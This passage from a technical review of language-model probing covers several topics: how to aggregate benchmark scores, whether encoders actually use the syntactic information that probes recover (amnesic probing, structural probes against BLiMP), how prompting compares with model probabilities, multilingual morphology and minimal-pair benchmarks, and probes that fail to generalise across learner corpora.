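Majority voting avoids this when it gives a consistent order, but it can also produce a cycle. In Gordienko and colleagues' example from formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. They found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. One condition that rules out cycles is that the models can be arranged on a line so that each criterion ranks them lower the further they are from that criterion's best point. This held for all 57 subjects in 41% of the settings they tested. Cycles should be rarer in probing, because Holmes's fields agree with each other more than accuracy does with speed.

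The new design wins a vote by field among the five encoders, beating the wider RoPE encoder in four fields and each of the other three in all five. Adding another encoder cannot change the outcome between any two of these five, but a majority vote ignores the minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) applies voting theory to a public leaderboard built from users' votes, on the principle that a large group of voters with similar preferences deserves fair representation in the result. In probing, the discourse datasets could be treated as such a group, in which case a shortlist of three encoders should include one that is strong on discourse even if it ranks lower overall.

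None of these methods suits every purpose, and *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) sensibly recommends using several at once, including the mean and Bradley–Terry.

### What to publish beside a mean

The problems above suggest what a probing paper should report with its averages.

1. The score on every dataset, with the number of labels and the chance level. Readers can then choose their own weights and corrections.
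2. Wins, ties and losses against a rival with equally long vectors, which for the new design are 35, 12 and 18.
3. The average under at least two weightings, for example by dataset and by phenomenon, with a warning if the order of the models changes.
4. The spread of scores over separately trained copies of each encoder, apart from the spread over probe seeds.
5. Any datasets left out, and whether the researchers chose the rule for leaving them out before seeing the results.

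Only the fourth item takes a lot of compute, because every design has to be pre-trained several times. Redrawing the FlashHolmes training samples takes little compute and is a partial substitute, but it would not show how much a lead depends on chance in a single pre-training run.

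## Whether models use the information a probe finds

A high probing score shows that a classifier can recover a property from a model's vectors. Papers often go further and conclude that the model knows the property. Waldis and colleagues, for example, use probe scores to approximate a model's "understanding" of a phenomenon. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Suppose a probe recovers this link from an encoder's vectors. To conclude that the encoder knows agreement, one has to accept four more claims:

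1. The vectors contain the link itself, and not just something that usually goes with it.
2. Training put the link there because it helps the model predict words.
3. Later computations in the model read it.
4. A model whose vectors show the link more clearly follows the rule more reliably.

Control tasks and untrained baselines help test the claim about what the vectors contain. The other claims need different evidence, and much of that evidence is against them.

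### Properties the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a model encodes only what its training task requires. They trained sentence models on natural language inference. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help the model. They made two similar versions, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. They compared each version with a same-sized random sample of the full data, and probed all the models for the property held constant.

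The table gives the probe's accuracy for a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and averages its vectors. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Starting word vectors | Random sample | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pre-trained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | pre-trained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | pre-trained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
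| Subject number | random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property was useful in training. The lower half of the table shows that much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the networks in the upper half started from. These vectors already distinguish "walked" from "walks", and training on the inference task did not erase the difference. When tense is constant in the training data, training does not push the network to encode it or to remove it.

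In a second experiment, which avoids inherited information, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Its accuracy fell when the network's vectors were smaller, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information irrelevant to its task.

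These networks are much simpler than BERT and were trained on much narrower tasks. Encoders learn to predict hidden words, and almost anything that narrows down the possible words helps, so an encoder is unlikely to represent agreement without using it. Holmes also tests sentence length, which an encoder could easily represent but not use, and the probing score would not distinguish the two cases.

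### Removing a property from the vectors

A more direct way to test for use is to remove the property and see what happens to the model's predictions. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and deleted the direction that the probe relied on. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, the new vector is

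$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w.$$

That probe now fails, but another linear probe may still succeed using a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until no linear probe did better than always giving the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

Removing a property with dozens of labels can mean deleting hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would harm almost any prediction. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage from removing each property with the damage from deleting the same number of random directions. Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than the random deletions did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end had hardly any effect, although probes could recover it. How well a probe recovered a property did not predict how much BERT's predictions depended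 on it.

A weakness of this method is that it relies on the probe to identify the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe is likely to use other, correlated features even when the property's own features would be enough for a perfect score. Deleting the probe's direction can then leave part of the property in place and damage other information in the representation.

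Suppose each sentence's vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for past tense and −1 for present, and the second is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. In the probe's training sentences, past tense and plural subjects mostly occur together, so a probe trained for a limited time puts weight on both and learns the direction (0.8, 0.6). Deleting that direction leaves one number per sentence, its position along (−0.6, 0.8).

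| Sentence | Original vector | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Past, plural | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| Past, singular | (1, −1) | −1.4 |
| Present, plural | (−1, 1) | 1.4 |
| Present, singular | (−1, −1) | −0.2 |

If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, a new linear probe can still get tense right 75% of the time by answering "past" for any value below −0.8. The procedure therefore runs a second round and deletes the only remaining direction. Every sentence now has the same vector, so the model has lost subject number as well as tense. A researcher who saw the model's predictions get much worse would wrongly attribute this to the loss of tense alone.

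Elazar and colleagues partly address this with another control, in which they gave the model the true labels back after the deletion and checked whether its predictions recovered. Recovery suggests that the missing property caused the damage, but does not prove it, because the labels also restore part of any information correlated with them.

Their results for phrase boundaries are somewhat safer than those for parts of speech, because deleting too much can only add damage and the deletion did hardly any. But the property may have survived in a form that BERT can still use and a linear probe misses. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) cites similar work by Tucker and colleagues, who erased syntactic information from vectors. This sometimes changed the model's behaviour as predicted, though not consistently across models or probes. Deletion experiments are good evidence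 that a property can be decodable without being used, but weaker evidence about which properties a particular encoder uses.

### Syntax probes and grammatical behaviour in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues asked whether models with higher syntax probing scores also make better grammatical choices. They compared 32 models, ranging from 14 million to 8 billion parameters, without altering any vectors. The models were 21 decoders, four encoder-decoders and seven encoders (three sizes of ELECTRA, two of RoBERTa and two of DeBERTa-v2).

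Their main probe, the structural probe, tries to recover a sentence's dependency tree. It learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of edges between words } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the tree}.$$

In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", "prints" is the subject of "aggravate", so the two words are one edge apart in the syntax tree. "Vase" is two edges from the verb, even though the two words are adjacent. The probe's predicted tree is the one that joins all the words with the shortest total predicted distance, and its score is the share of true edges it contains. This sentence has six true edges, so a predicted tree with four of them scores 0.67.

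A second probe replaces $B$ with a rotation followed by a rescaling of each coordinate. A third predicts, for every word, the word it depends on. Agarwal and colleagues trained the probes on about 40,000 newspaper sentences. They first subtracted each word's starting vector to reduce the influence of its meaning, and chose the best layer. They also trained a control probe, unrelated to sentence structure, to predict how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe.

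They measured behaviour by how often a model gives the acceptable sentence of a BLiMP pair the higher probability. Encoders do not assign a probability to a whole sentence, so Agarwal and colleagues used the pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides one word at a time and adds up the results:

$$\text{PLL}(S) = \sum_i \log P(w_i \mid \text{all the other words of } S).$$

They then fitted a straight line to the 32 models' BLiMP accuracies as a function of their probing scores.

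| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, in the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, in the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the tree is expected to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted R² is R² corrected for the number of predictors. None of the syntax probes explains more than 5% of the variation between models. The control probe that uses the same layers as the structural probe does almost as well, and the only significant result in the table is for a control.

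The results for single phenomena are no better. Only two of the 39 comparisons (three probes on 13 phenomena) are significant. Both concern anaphor agreement, the choice between "himself" and "herself", and both come from probes that measure tree distance. The control probe significantly predicts irregular verb forms, which have little to do with the GloVe distances it was trained on, so an isolated success may be a coincidence. For subject-verb agreement, the slope is slightly negative for all three syntax probes.

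The most direct test of use looks at individual sentences. To choose "aggravate" over "aggravates", a model needs to connect the verb to "prints", so the edge between them should matter. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the relevant edge and whether the model chose the correct sentence in four difficult BLiMP paradigms, two on agreement and two on questions with a moved phrase. On three of the four, the two outcomes matched for only 40% to 60% of the sentences in most models, close to the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses. Models also did not generally choose better when the probe recovered the tree more accurately. Only 8 of the 67 paradigms had at least five models with significantly higher tree scores on the pairs they got right.

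The results across models support a weaker conclusion than Agarwal and colleagues' claim that probing for syntax "does not at all predict" performance on such tests. With 32 models, a correlation has to exceed 0.35 to be significant. The structural probe's correlation is 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. For a single phenomenon, the correction for multiple comparisons raises this threshold to about 0.5.

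The paper lists the versions of ELECTRA that learned to spot replaced words, which have no trained component for predicting words. If ELECTRA's BLiMP scores come from these versions, three of the 32 points are close to noise, which would partly hide any real relationship. The sentence-level results are harder to dismiss because they compare sentences within a single model.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a tree can be decoded, whereas Holmes uses the same BLiMP sentences to train a probe that separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences directly. The Holmes probe could succeed without any tree, and its score might follow the model's own choices more closely than a tree probe's score does. Testing this requires comparing an acceptability probe with the model's probabilities.

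### Probes, probabilities and prompts on the same grammar

Besides probing, researchers can study a language model through the probabilities it assigns to text and its answers to questions. Hu and Levy compared these two methods in three Flan-T5 models, which are instruction-tuned encoder-decoders, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. To test agreement, the direct method gives the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". The prompted method puts the same words inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that interpreted the question perfectly would assign the same probabilities with both methods.

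The study compared prompting with direct probability measurements on four tasks: predicting a final word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging single sentences, and choosing the better of two sentences. The last two tasks tested grammar, with 735 items from BLiMP and SyntaxGym, a similar collection. Direct probabilities nearly always gave the best result. The main exceptions were some of the Flan-T5 models on word prediction and the GPT-3.5 models on plausibility. Prompts worked better when they showed both sentences of a pair. The further a prompt was from plain word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

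Hu and Levy tried only three wordings per task and gave no worked examples. They also left out chat models, because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* partly updates their result by prompting six decoders with a few examples. Linear probes were more accurate than these prompts on single sentences for every model and dataset. However, the decoders were base models without instruction tuning, and the smaller ones may be too weak to learn from examples in a prompt.

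The gap is therefore unlikely to be the same size in the chat models of 2026, which follow instructions far better than GPT-3.5 did. For them, a yes-or-no question about a sentence is probably a reasonable test of grammar, and often the only one available, because their developers seldom give access to vectors or full probabilities. A wrong answer is still ambiguous, though, and prompting still isn't an option for encoders.

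Waldis and colleagues ranked 40 decoders by probing and by prompting, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings. Most of the prompted scores were below random guessing, so the prompted ranking was largely noise and no valid measure could have agreed with it. The result is evidence against these prompts but not for the probes. Comparing the probing ranking with one based on sentence probabilities on the same BLiMP datasets would have been far more informative.

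Holmes agrees better with the OpenLLM leaderboard. The rank correlations between them are 0.55 to 0.58 for syntax, semantics and discourse, and higher for morphology and reasoning. The 0.78 for reasoning means the two rankings order 89% of model pairs the same way. The pattern is similar for three of the leaderboard's tests, on school and professional knowledge, mathematics, and common misconceptions, though the correlations are lower for the misconceptions test. Model size probably explains much of this agreement, so it doesn't show that the models use the information Holmes's probes find.

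### A probe for grammaticality beside the model's own probabilities

*Implicit Representations* also makes the comparison the Holmes paper lacks. It took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged them by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. A linear probe was trained to tell the originals from the damaged versions using the last token's vector, from the layer that worked best on held-out data. The researchers then tested the probe on BLiMP, SyntaxGym and CoLA, whose sentences were not in its training data, and compared it with the model's average log-probability per token for each sentence.

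| Test | Guessing | Model's probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, choosing within a pair | 50% | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, any acceptable sentence against any unacceptable one | 50% | 58–62% | 71–79% |
| CoLA, any acceptable sentence against any unacceptable one | 50% | 62–70% | 74–82% |
| SyntaxGym, any acceptable sentence against any unacceptable one | 50% | 49–56% | 55–71% |

The ranges cover the six models. The probe's lead is largest when the sentences are not matched, as expected, because a sentence's probability also reflects how common its words are and how likely its content is. Most of this cancels out within a minimal pair. On tests of plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" against "The actor won the battle", probabilities do better than the probe. So the information the probe finds is closer to grammar than to general likelihood.

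On BLiMP's ellipsis pairs, however, the probabilities were more accurate than the probe for all six models, at 82% to 89% against 71% to 78%. Random insertions and deletions may be poor training for spotting a badly formed ellipsis.

The probe's scores correlate only weakly with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. The rank correlation on BLiMP is between 0.23 and 0.31, and adding the probability as an extra input did not consistently improve the probe. The paper concludes that the models have acquired a distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that differs from probability. The result is less encouraging about whether the models use this distinction, because their output reflects it only faintly. The experiments did not intervene on the probe's direction, so it is unknown whether the models rely on it when they predict words.

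Probes that used only 0.01% of the activations across all layers, about ten of them, still worked well, and even randomly chosen sets of the same size did better than chance. This suggests that a clean intervention would be hard, because deleting one copy of such widely spread information may leave many others.

### Predicting the vectors from linguistic features

Probing scores for different properties are not on a common scale. *Beyond Decodability* deals with this by reversing the direction. Its encoding probe is a linear regression that takes linguistic features of a token as input and predicts the model's vector. The error is the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression leaves unexplained,

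$$\text{UV} = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2.$$

The researchers then leave out one group of features, refit the regression and see how much the error grows. If the error doesn't grow, the other features already account for whatever that group contributes.

Syntax is hard to separate from word identity because grammatical categories are closely tied to particular words. In this study, fixed word vectors alone predicted the right part of speech 63% of the time. The encoding probe predicted BERT's vectors from two groups of features. The lexical group consisted of fixed word vectors, and the syntactic group consisted of each word's part of speech, dependency label, and position and depth in the tree, along with the size of the sentence and its tree. On about 180,000 tokens from transcribed audiobooks, leaving out either group made BERT's vectors harder to predict in every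 layer. The syntactic features therefore explain something that word identity doesn't, which is good evidence that BERT's vectors contain syntactic as well as lexical information. RoBERTa and ModernBERT gave similar results.

Leaving out the lexical features did more damage than leaving out the syntactic ones, but this comparison is less reliable because the lexical group has 100 numbers per word, and a larger group can explain more. When the researchers compressed the lexical group to 25 numbers for a speech model, it kept only about 57% of its contribution, and with 10 numbers about 29%.

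How much variation a feature explains doesn't show how important it is to the model. Suppose that one of a vector's 768 numbers marks whether the subject is plural, and that all the numbers vary equally and independently. That number accounts for only 0.13% of the variation, so an encoding probe would explain almost as much without the plural feature. But a linear probe can read the number perfectly, and so can the model's next layer, which may need it to choose between "is" and "are". Like ordinary probes, encoding probes are observational, so they show what the vectors contain but not how the model uses it.

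### What users of encoders need to know

People who use probes can answer most of these objections by claiming only that the information is available to a later classifier, not that the model uses it. Ravichander and colleagues object to using probes to find out what a model relies on, but they agree that probing shows what information a representation offers to a system built on top of it.

Many users of encoders only need to know whether a classifier can extract the information from the encoder's vectors. Someone who stores vectors for a million documents and trains a small classifier on them is doing what a probing experiment does. If their classifier can use the information about negation, it does not matter to them whether BERT itself does. A Holmes score can therefore be a valid measure of what a classifier can extract even if the model does not use that information, but such evidence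 does count against calling the score "understanding".

The reply does not apply to search systems, which usually compare whole vectors by their cosine. A property that accounts for 0.13% of the variation has almost no effect on that comparison, even if a probe finds it easily. For search, the share of variation that a property explains is a more useful measure, and a small retrieval test is better still.

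Fine-tuning is the hardest case because it changes the vectors. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) found that accuracies on only three probing tests could predict how well models would do after fine-tuning, with errors 40% to 80% smaller than those of their baselines. This is the most encouraging evidence that probing scores are useful for choosing between models. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned models rely on the probed properties, because a general difference in quality between models would produce the same pattern. Also, if someone picks three tests out of many because they fit best, the errors will be larger on new models.

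Other findings point the other way. Tamkin and colleagues found a mismatch between the features that probe well and those that matter in fine-tuning. Waldis and colleagues cite two studies, one of them their own, in which fine-tuning on practical tasks weakened the linguistic information in the vectors. A profile made before fine-tuning may therefore not describe the model afterwards.

| Planned use | Most relevant measurement |
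|---|---|
| Train a classifier on frozen vectors | Probing scores, with the same layer and pooling as in the planned system |
| Search by comparing vectors | A small retrieval test |
| Fine-tune the encoder | Probing scores to narrow the list, then short fine-tuning runs on the task itself |
| Explain why the model makes a prediction | Deletion or another intervention, with controls for random directions and correlated features |

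## Benchmarks for languages other than English

Holmes tests only English, which is a poor language for testing morphology because it uses word order and small separate words for much of what other languages express inside the word. *LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Turkish "katılamayanlardan", one word that means "he or she is one of the people who cannot participate". Languages also differ in case, the marking on a noun that shows its role in the sentence. In Russian "molotkom" ("with a hammer"), for instance, the ending expresses "with". *LINSPECTOR* cites a survey of 261 languages in which 100 have no case marking (the survey counts English among them) and 24 have ten or more cases.

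*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) used one procedure to look for usable tests of case, gender, number and tense in 42 languages. It found two for English, 12 for Icelandic and 13 for Russian.

### Where the labels come from

Most of these benchmarks take their labels from Universal Dependencies, UniMorph or both. Universal Dependencies has treebanks for over 160 languages, all annotated in one scheme that tags individual words with features such as "plural" or "past". UniMorph is a dictionary of inflected forms that lists "saw", for example, as both the past tense of "see" and a singular noun.

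UniMorph lists words without sentences, so an ambiguous form has no single correct label. For example, German "Teilnehmerinnen" (female participants) can be accusative, dative or genitive. Şahin and colleagues removed such forms from most of their tasks. In German, about 26% of forms were ambiguous. A treebank can keep them because the sentence shows which reading is meant. Treebanks are therefore the better source for testing encoders, though their labels also reflect the kinds of text they contain.

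### Probes for word forms

LINSPECTOR has 15 kinds of task across 24 languages. Şahin and colleagues used it to test four sets of fixed word vectors and ELMo in five of those languages, giving ELMo one word at a time. On the Finnish case task, always choosing the most common label scores 30%. The word2vec vectors, which treat each word as an indivisible unit, scored 60%, and ELMo, which builds its vectors from characters, scored 97%.

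In one LINSPECTOR task, the probe must tell real German words from invented ones such as "Schlauben". The MUSE vectors came first with 97%, although they were last or second to last on every other German task. The probe could use a shortcut, because Şahin and colleagues gave every word outside MUSE's vocabulary the same vector, and it only had to recognise that vector. The original study included no BERT-type encoder, but later work has applied the tasks to newer models. For example, *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) uses them to probe a model layer by layer.

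Acs and colleagues built 247 tasks that probe words in sentences, each with 2,000 training sentences. No target word appears in both the training and test data, so a probe can't succeed by memorising words. Average accuracy across the tasks was 91.8% with XLM-RoBERTa and 90.4% with multilingual BERT. A small network that reads the sentence letter by letter, trained only on the same 2,000 sentences, reached 85.0%. Pre-training therefore adds only five to seven points on average, but much more for case and gender in Slavic languages.

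Rich word forms also complicate the choice of vector to represent a word. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits the target words into 3.1 pieces on average, and XLM-RoBERTa's into 2.6. Acs and colleagues found that the last piece's vector worked better than the first's in 98% of the tasks, probably because endings carry so much of the grammar. Holmes averages the vectors of a word's pieces, and averaging would need to be tested again in a Finnish or Turkish version.

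The probes also relied more on the words before the target than on those after it in 172 of the 247 tasks. Decoders, which can't see the words after the target, might therefore be at less of a disadvantage on these tasks than expected, but the study didn't test any.

The largest collection, from *Universal and Independent* (Serikov, Protasov and colleagues, 2022), has 1,927 tasks on 80 grammatical features in 104 languages. It gives a linear probe the start marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Multilingual BERT scored slightly higher than XLM-RoBERTa in this study, the reverse of the other study's result. The two studies used different sizes of XLM-RoBERTa. The start marker may also explain the difference, since Nastase and Merlo found that XLM-RoBERTa's start marker did far worse than its averaged vectors on English morphology. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource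 Languages* (2020) found that the ranking of encoders changed with design choices such as the classifier and the amount of training data.

Serikov and colleagues report that both models handle features common in European languages better than features such as Hebrew verb patterns or Wolof noun classes. This is plausible, given how much European text the models trained on. But the probing data are very uneven, with over a million examples for Latin and 79 for Akuntsu, a language of Brazil, so a low score on Akuntsu shows little about the encoder.

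Some grammatical information carries over between languages. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, trained probes on multilingual BERT in seven languages and tested them on six others. The probes still recognised nouns well, but not adjectives.

### Minimal pairs and the trouble with translation

Minimal-pair sets test which sentences a model prefers instead of testing its representations. The quickest way to build one is to translate an English set, as CLAMS did for French, German, Hebrew and Russian. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva et al., 2024) reports a manual check of the Russian pairs in CLAMS, in which 20% were judged implausible in meaning and another 15% did not isolate the phenomenon under test. The 40,100 acceptable sentences in the Russian set contain only 126 different words. Even a perfect translation would cover only the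 contrasts that English has.

Taktasheva and colleagues built a Russian benchmark from sentences in Wikipedia, news and books. They parsed the sentences automatically and applied rules that introduce one error into each. The benchmark has 45 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, including verb aspect and the cases that prepositions require. The team dropped sentences that the tested models had probably seen in training. Linguistics students judged 94% of a sample to be sound.

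The Russian evaluation covered nine encoders and 16 decoders. Models trained for Russian generally did better than multilingual ones, but even the best fell short of native speakers, who scored above 95%. The multilingual encoder mDeBERTa scored close to chance. This may reflect the evaluation method, because mDeBERTa, like ELECTRA, was trained to detect replaced words.

Chinese has at least three minimal-pair benchmarks. CLiMP (2021) adapts BLiMP's templates and has 16 paradigms, while SLING (2022) has 38, built from treebank sentences. ZhoBLiMP (2024) combines paradigms adapted from BLiMP with others specific to Chinese, drawn from syntax journals and textbooks. When Taktasheva and colleagues ran multilingual models on several such benchmarks, agreement scores differed between benchmarks by up to 20 points for Chinese and 35 for Russian. Comparisons between languages are therefore unreliable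 unless all the tests were built the same way.

Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, used one procedure for 101 languages. They took sentences from Universal Dependencies and changed the verb's number, person or gender, which gave 128,321 pairs. The difficulty is that this doesn't always produce an error. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb. They therefore estimated from the treebanks how often the verb matches its subject,

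$$P(\text{verb is plural} \mid \text{subject is plural, word order}),$$

which is 0.99 in Dutch and 0.16 in Turkish when the subject comes first. They discarded a contrast if the probability was significantly below 0.9.

All 42 large models in the main comparison are decoders. The best two averaged 90.2%. Small models trained on a single language beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 of 70 languages and lost to it in seven. Models also made more mistakes when the tokenizer split the correct verb form into more pieces than the wrong one. Rare forms are usually split into more pieces, so word frequency may explain some of this.

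Agreement is also a relatively easy test. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers polarity items, such as "ever", and compares six models on 28 languages that it shares with MultiBLiMP. In Icelandic, the models averaged 66.7% on polarity items and 86.4% on agreement. However, the Icelandic polarity test has only 47 pairs, and one model, EuroLLM, scored 6.4% on it. Without EuroLLM, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11.

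### Latvian encoders

Someone working in a smaller language must choose between a multilingual encoder and one trained on that language alone. Znotins (2026), in *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian*, trained several encoders on 6.4 billion words of Latvian and compared them with earlier ones. The comparison fine-tunes every model, so it measures what the encoders can learn from labels and is not a probing result. The tasks include dependency parsing, word sense disambiguation and COPA, a reasoning test. The parsing score is the share of words for which the model finds both the right head and the right relation. In the word sense task, the model picks the dictionary definition that fits the sentence. COPA offers two possible causes or effects, so random guessing scores 50%.

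| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Parsing (%) | Word senses (%) | COPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Latvian DeBERTa | 111 | 92.9 | 78.9 | 76.2 |
| New Latvian RoBERTa | 124 | 92.7 | 71.4 | 61.8 |
| Earlier Latvian BERT (HPLT) | 124 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 54.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, larger | 560 | 92.5 | 76.9 | 50.5 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, smaller | 278 | 91.3 | 65.4 | 51.0 |
| Multilingual DeBERTa | 278 | 92.0 | 73.5 | 58.8 |
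| Multilingual BERT | 178 | 88.7 | 56.5 | 52.8 |

The new DeBERTa beats every multilingual encoder on these three tasks, but the earlier Latvian model trails the larger XLM-RoBERTa on parsing and word senses, so training on one language isn't enough by itself. Comparing models of the same design gives a better estimate of what Latvian-only training adds. For both DeBERTa and RoBERTa, the gain is about one point on parsing and five or six on word senses. Design matters as much, since the new DeBERTa beats the new RoBERTa by 7.5 points on word senses after training on the same text.

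Parameter counts exaggerate how much larger the multilingual models are. Over half of multilingual BERT's parameters are token embeddings for its large shared vocabulary, and its 12 layers are the same size as those of English BERT-base.

### Coverage of the five fields

None of the resources in the table covers all five of Holmes's fields.

| Resource | Languages | Size | What it tests | Content |
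|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINSPECTOR | 24 | 15 kinds of task | representations | mainly word forms |
| Acs and colleagues | 42 | 247 tasks | representations | case, gender, number, tense |
| Serikov and colleagues | 104 | 1,927 tasks | representations | grammatical features of words |
| MultiBLiMP | 101 | 128,321 pairs | sentence preferences | subject agreement |
| RuBLiMP | Russian | 45,000 pairs | sentence preferences | morphology, syntax, semantics |
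| CLiMP | Chinese | 16,000 pairs | sentence preferences | grammar, adapted from BLiMP |
| SLING | Chinese | 38,000 pairs | sentence preferences | grammar |

Serikov and colleagues observed in 2022 that most probing tasks concerned morphology or syntax, and that discourse tasks covering a single language were mostly in English. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019) extended the probing of sentence vectors to French, German, Spanish and Russian, but included no discourse tasks. The Latvian evaluation is unusually broad, covering grammar, word meaning and reasoning, but it has no discourse task either.

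Much of the material for a wider benchmark already exists. German and Spanish, for example, have treebanks, UniMorph entries and the rhetorical trees that Koto and colleagues used. Reasoning may be the hardest area to cover, because several of the available tests are translations. The Latvian COPA is a machine translation of the English one, and Znotins had to correct entries that earlier editors had missed.

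### Probes that learn the corpus instead of the property

Combining datasets from many sources creates another problem, because probes may not generalize from one source to another. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tested whether probes can read a writer's proficiency from a model's vectors. They used 6,049 texts by learners of seven languages, taken from nine collections and graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They tested seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, three of which let each token draw on context from both sides.

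They measured agreement with the human grades by quadratic weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the number of texts with human grade $i$ and predicted grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two were unrelated. An error of two levels costs four times as much as an error of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and unrelated grades give 0.

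| Test data | Probes, average | Baseline using only text, sentence and word length |
|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same collections | 0.587 | 0.446 |
| A collection left out of training | 0.379 | 0.336 |

On a new collection, the probes lost most of their lead over a baseline that uses only length. The encoder E5-Large held up best but averaged only 0.420.

In these collections, a probe can use a text's language or topic to help guess its proficiency grade. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are at level A2 or B1, so a probe that recognises Italian can usually narrow the grade to those two. In one English collection, all 488 texts answer the same question and 373 are at B2 or above, so the topic is also a cue to the grade. A random split puts the same cues in the training and test data, so using them can raise the probe's score.

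Shortcuts probably don't explain the whole drop. Some collections average the grades of several raters, and one uses the level of the learner's course, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would agree less well with a new collection's grades. Kappa also tends to be lower when a collection covers only a few levels. The length baseline also fell by a quarter.

Linguistic probes face the same risk when a dataset mixes languages. If a probe for grammatical gender trains on French and German together, recognising French is enough to rule out neuter. Acs et al. and Serikov et al. avoid this by training a separate probe for each language, but a probe can still use topic and style to predict labels within one language. The remedy is to test on a source that contributed no training data. Holmes allows one such test because it draws the same seven rhetorical tasks from two corpora. Researchers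 could train the probe for nucleus and satellite on the newspaper articles and test it on the other corpus.
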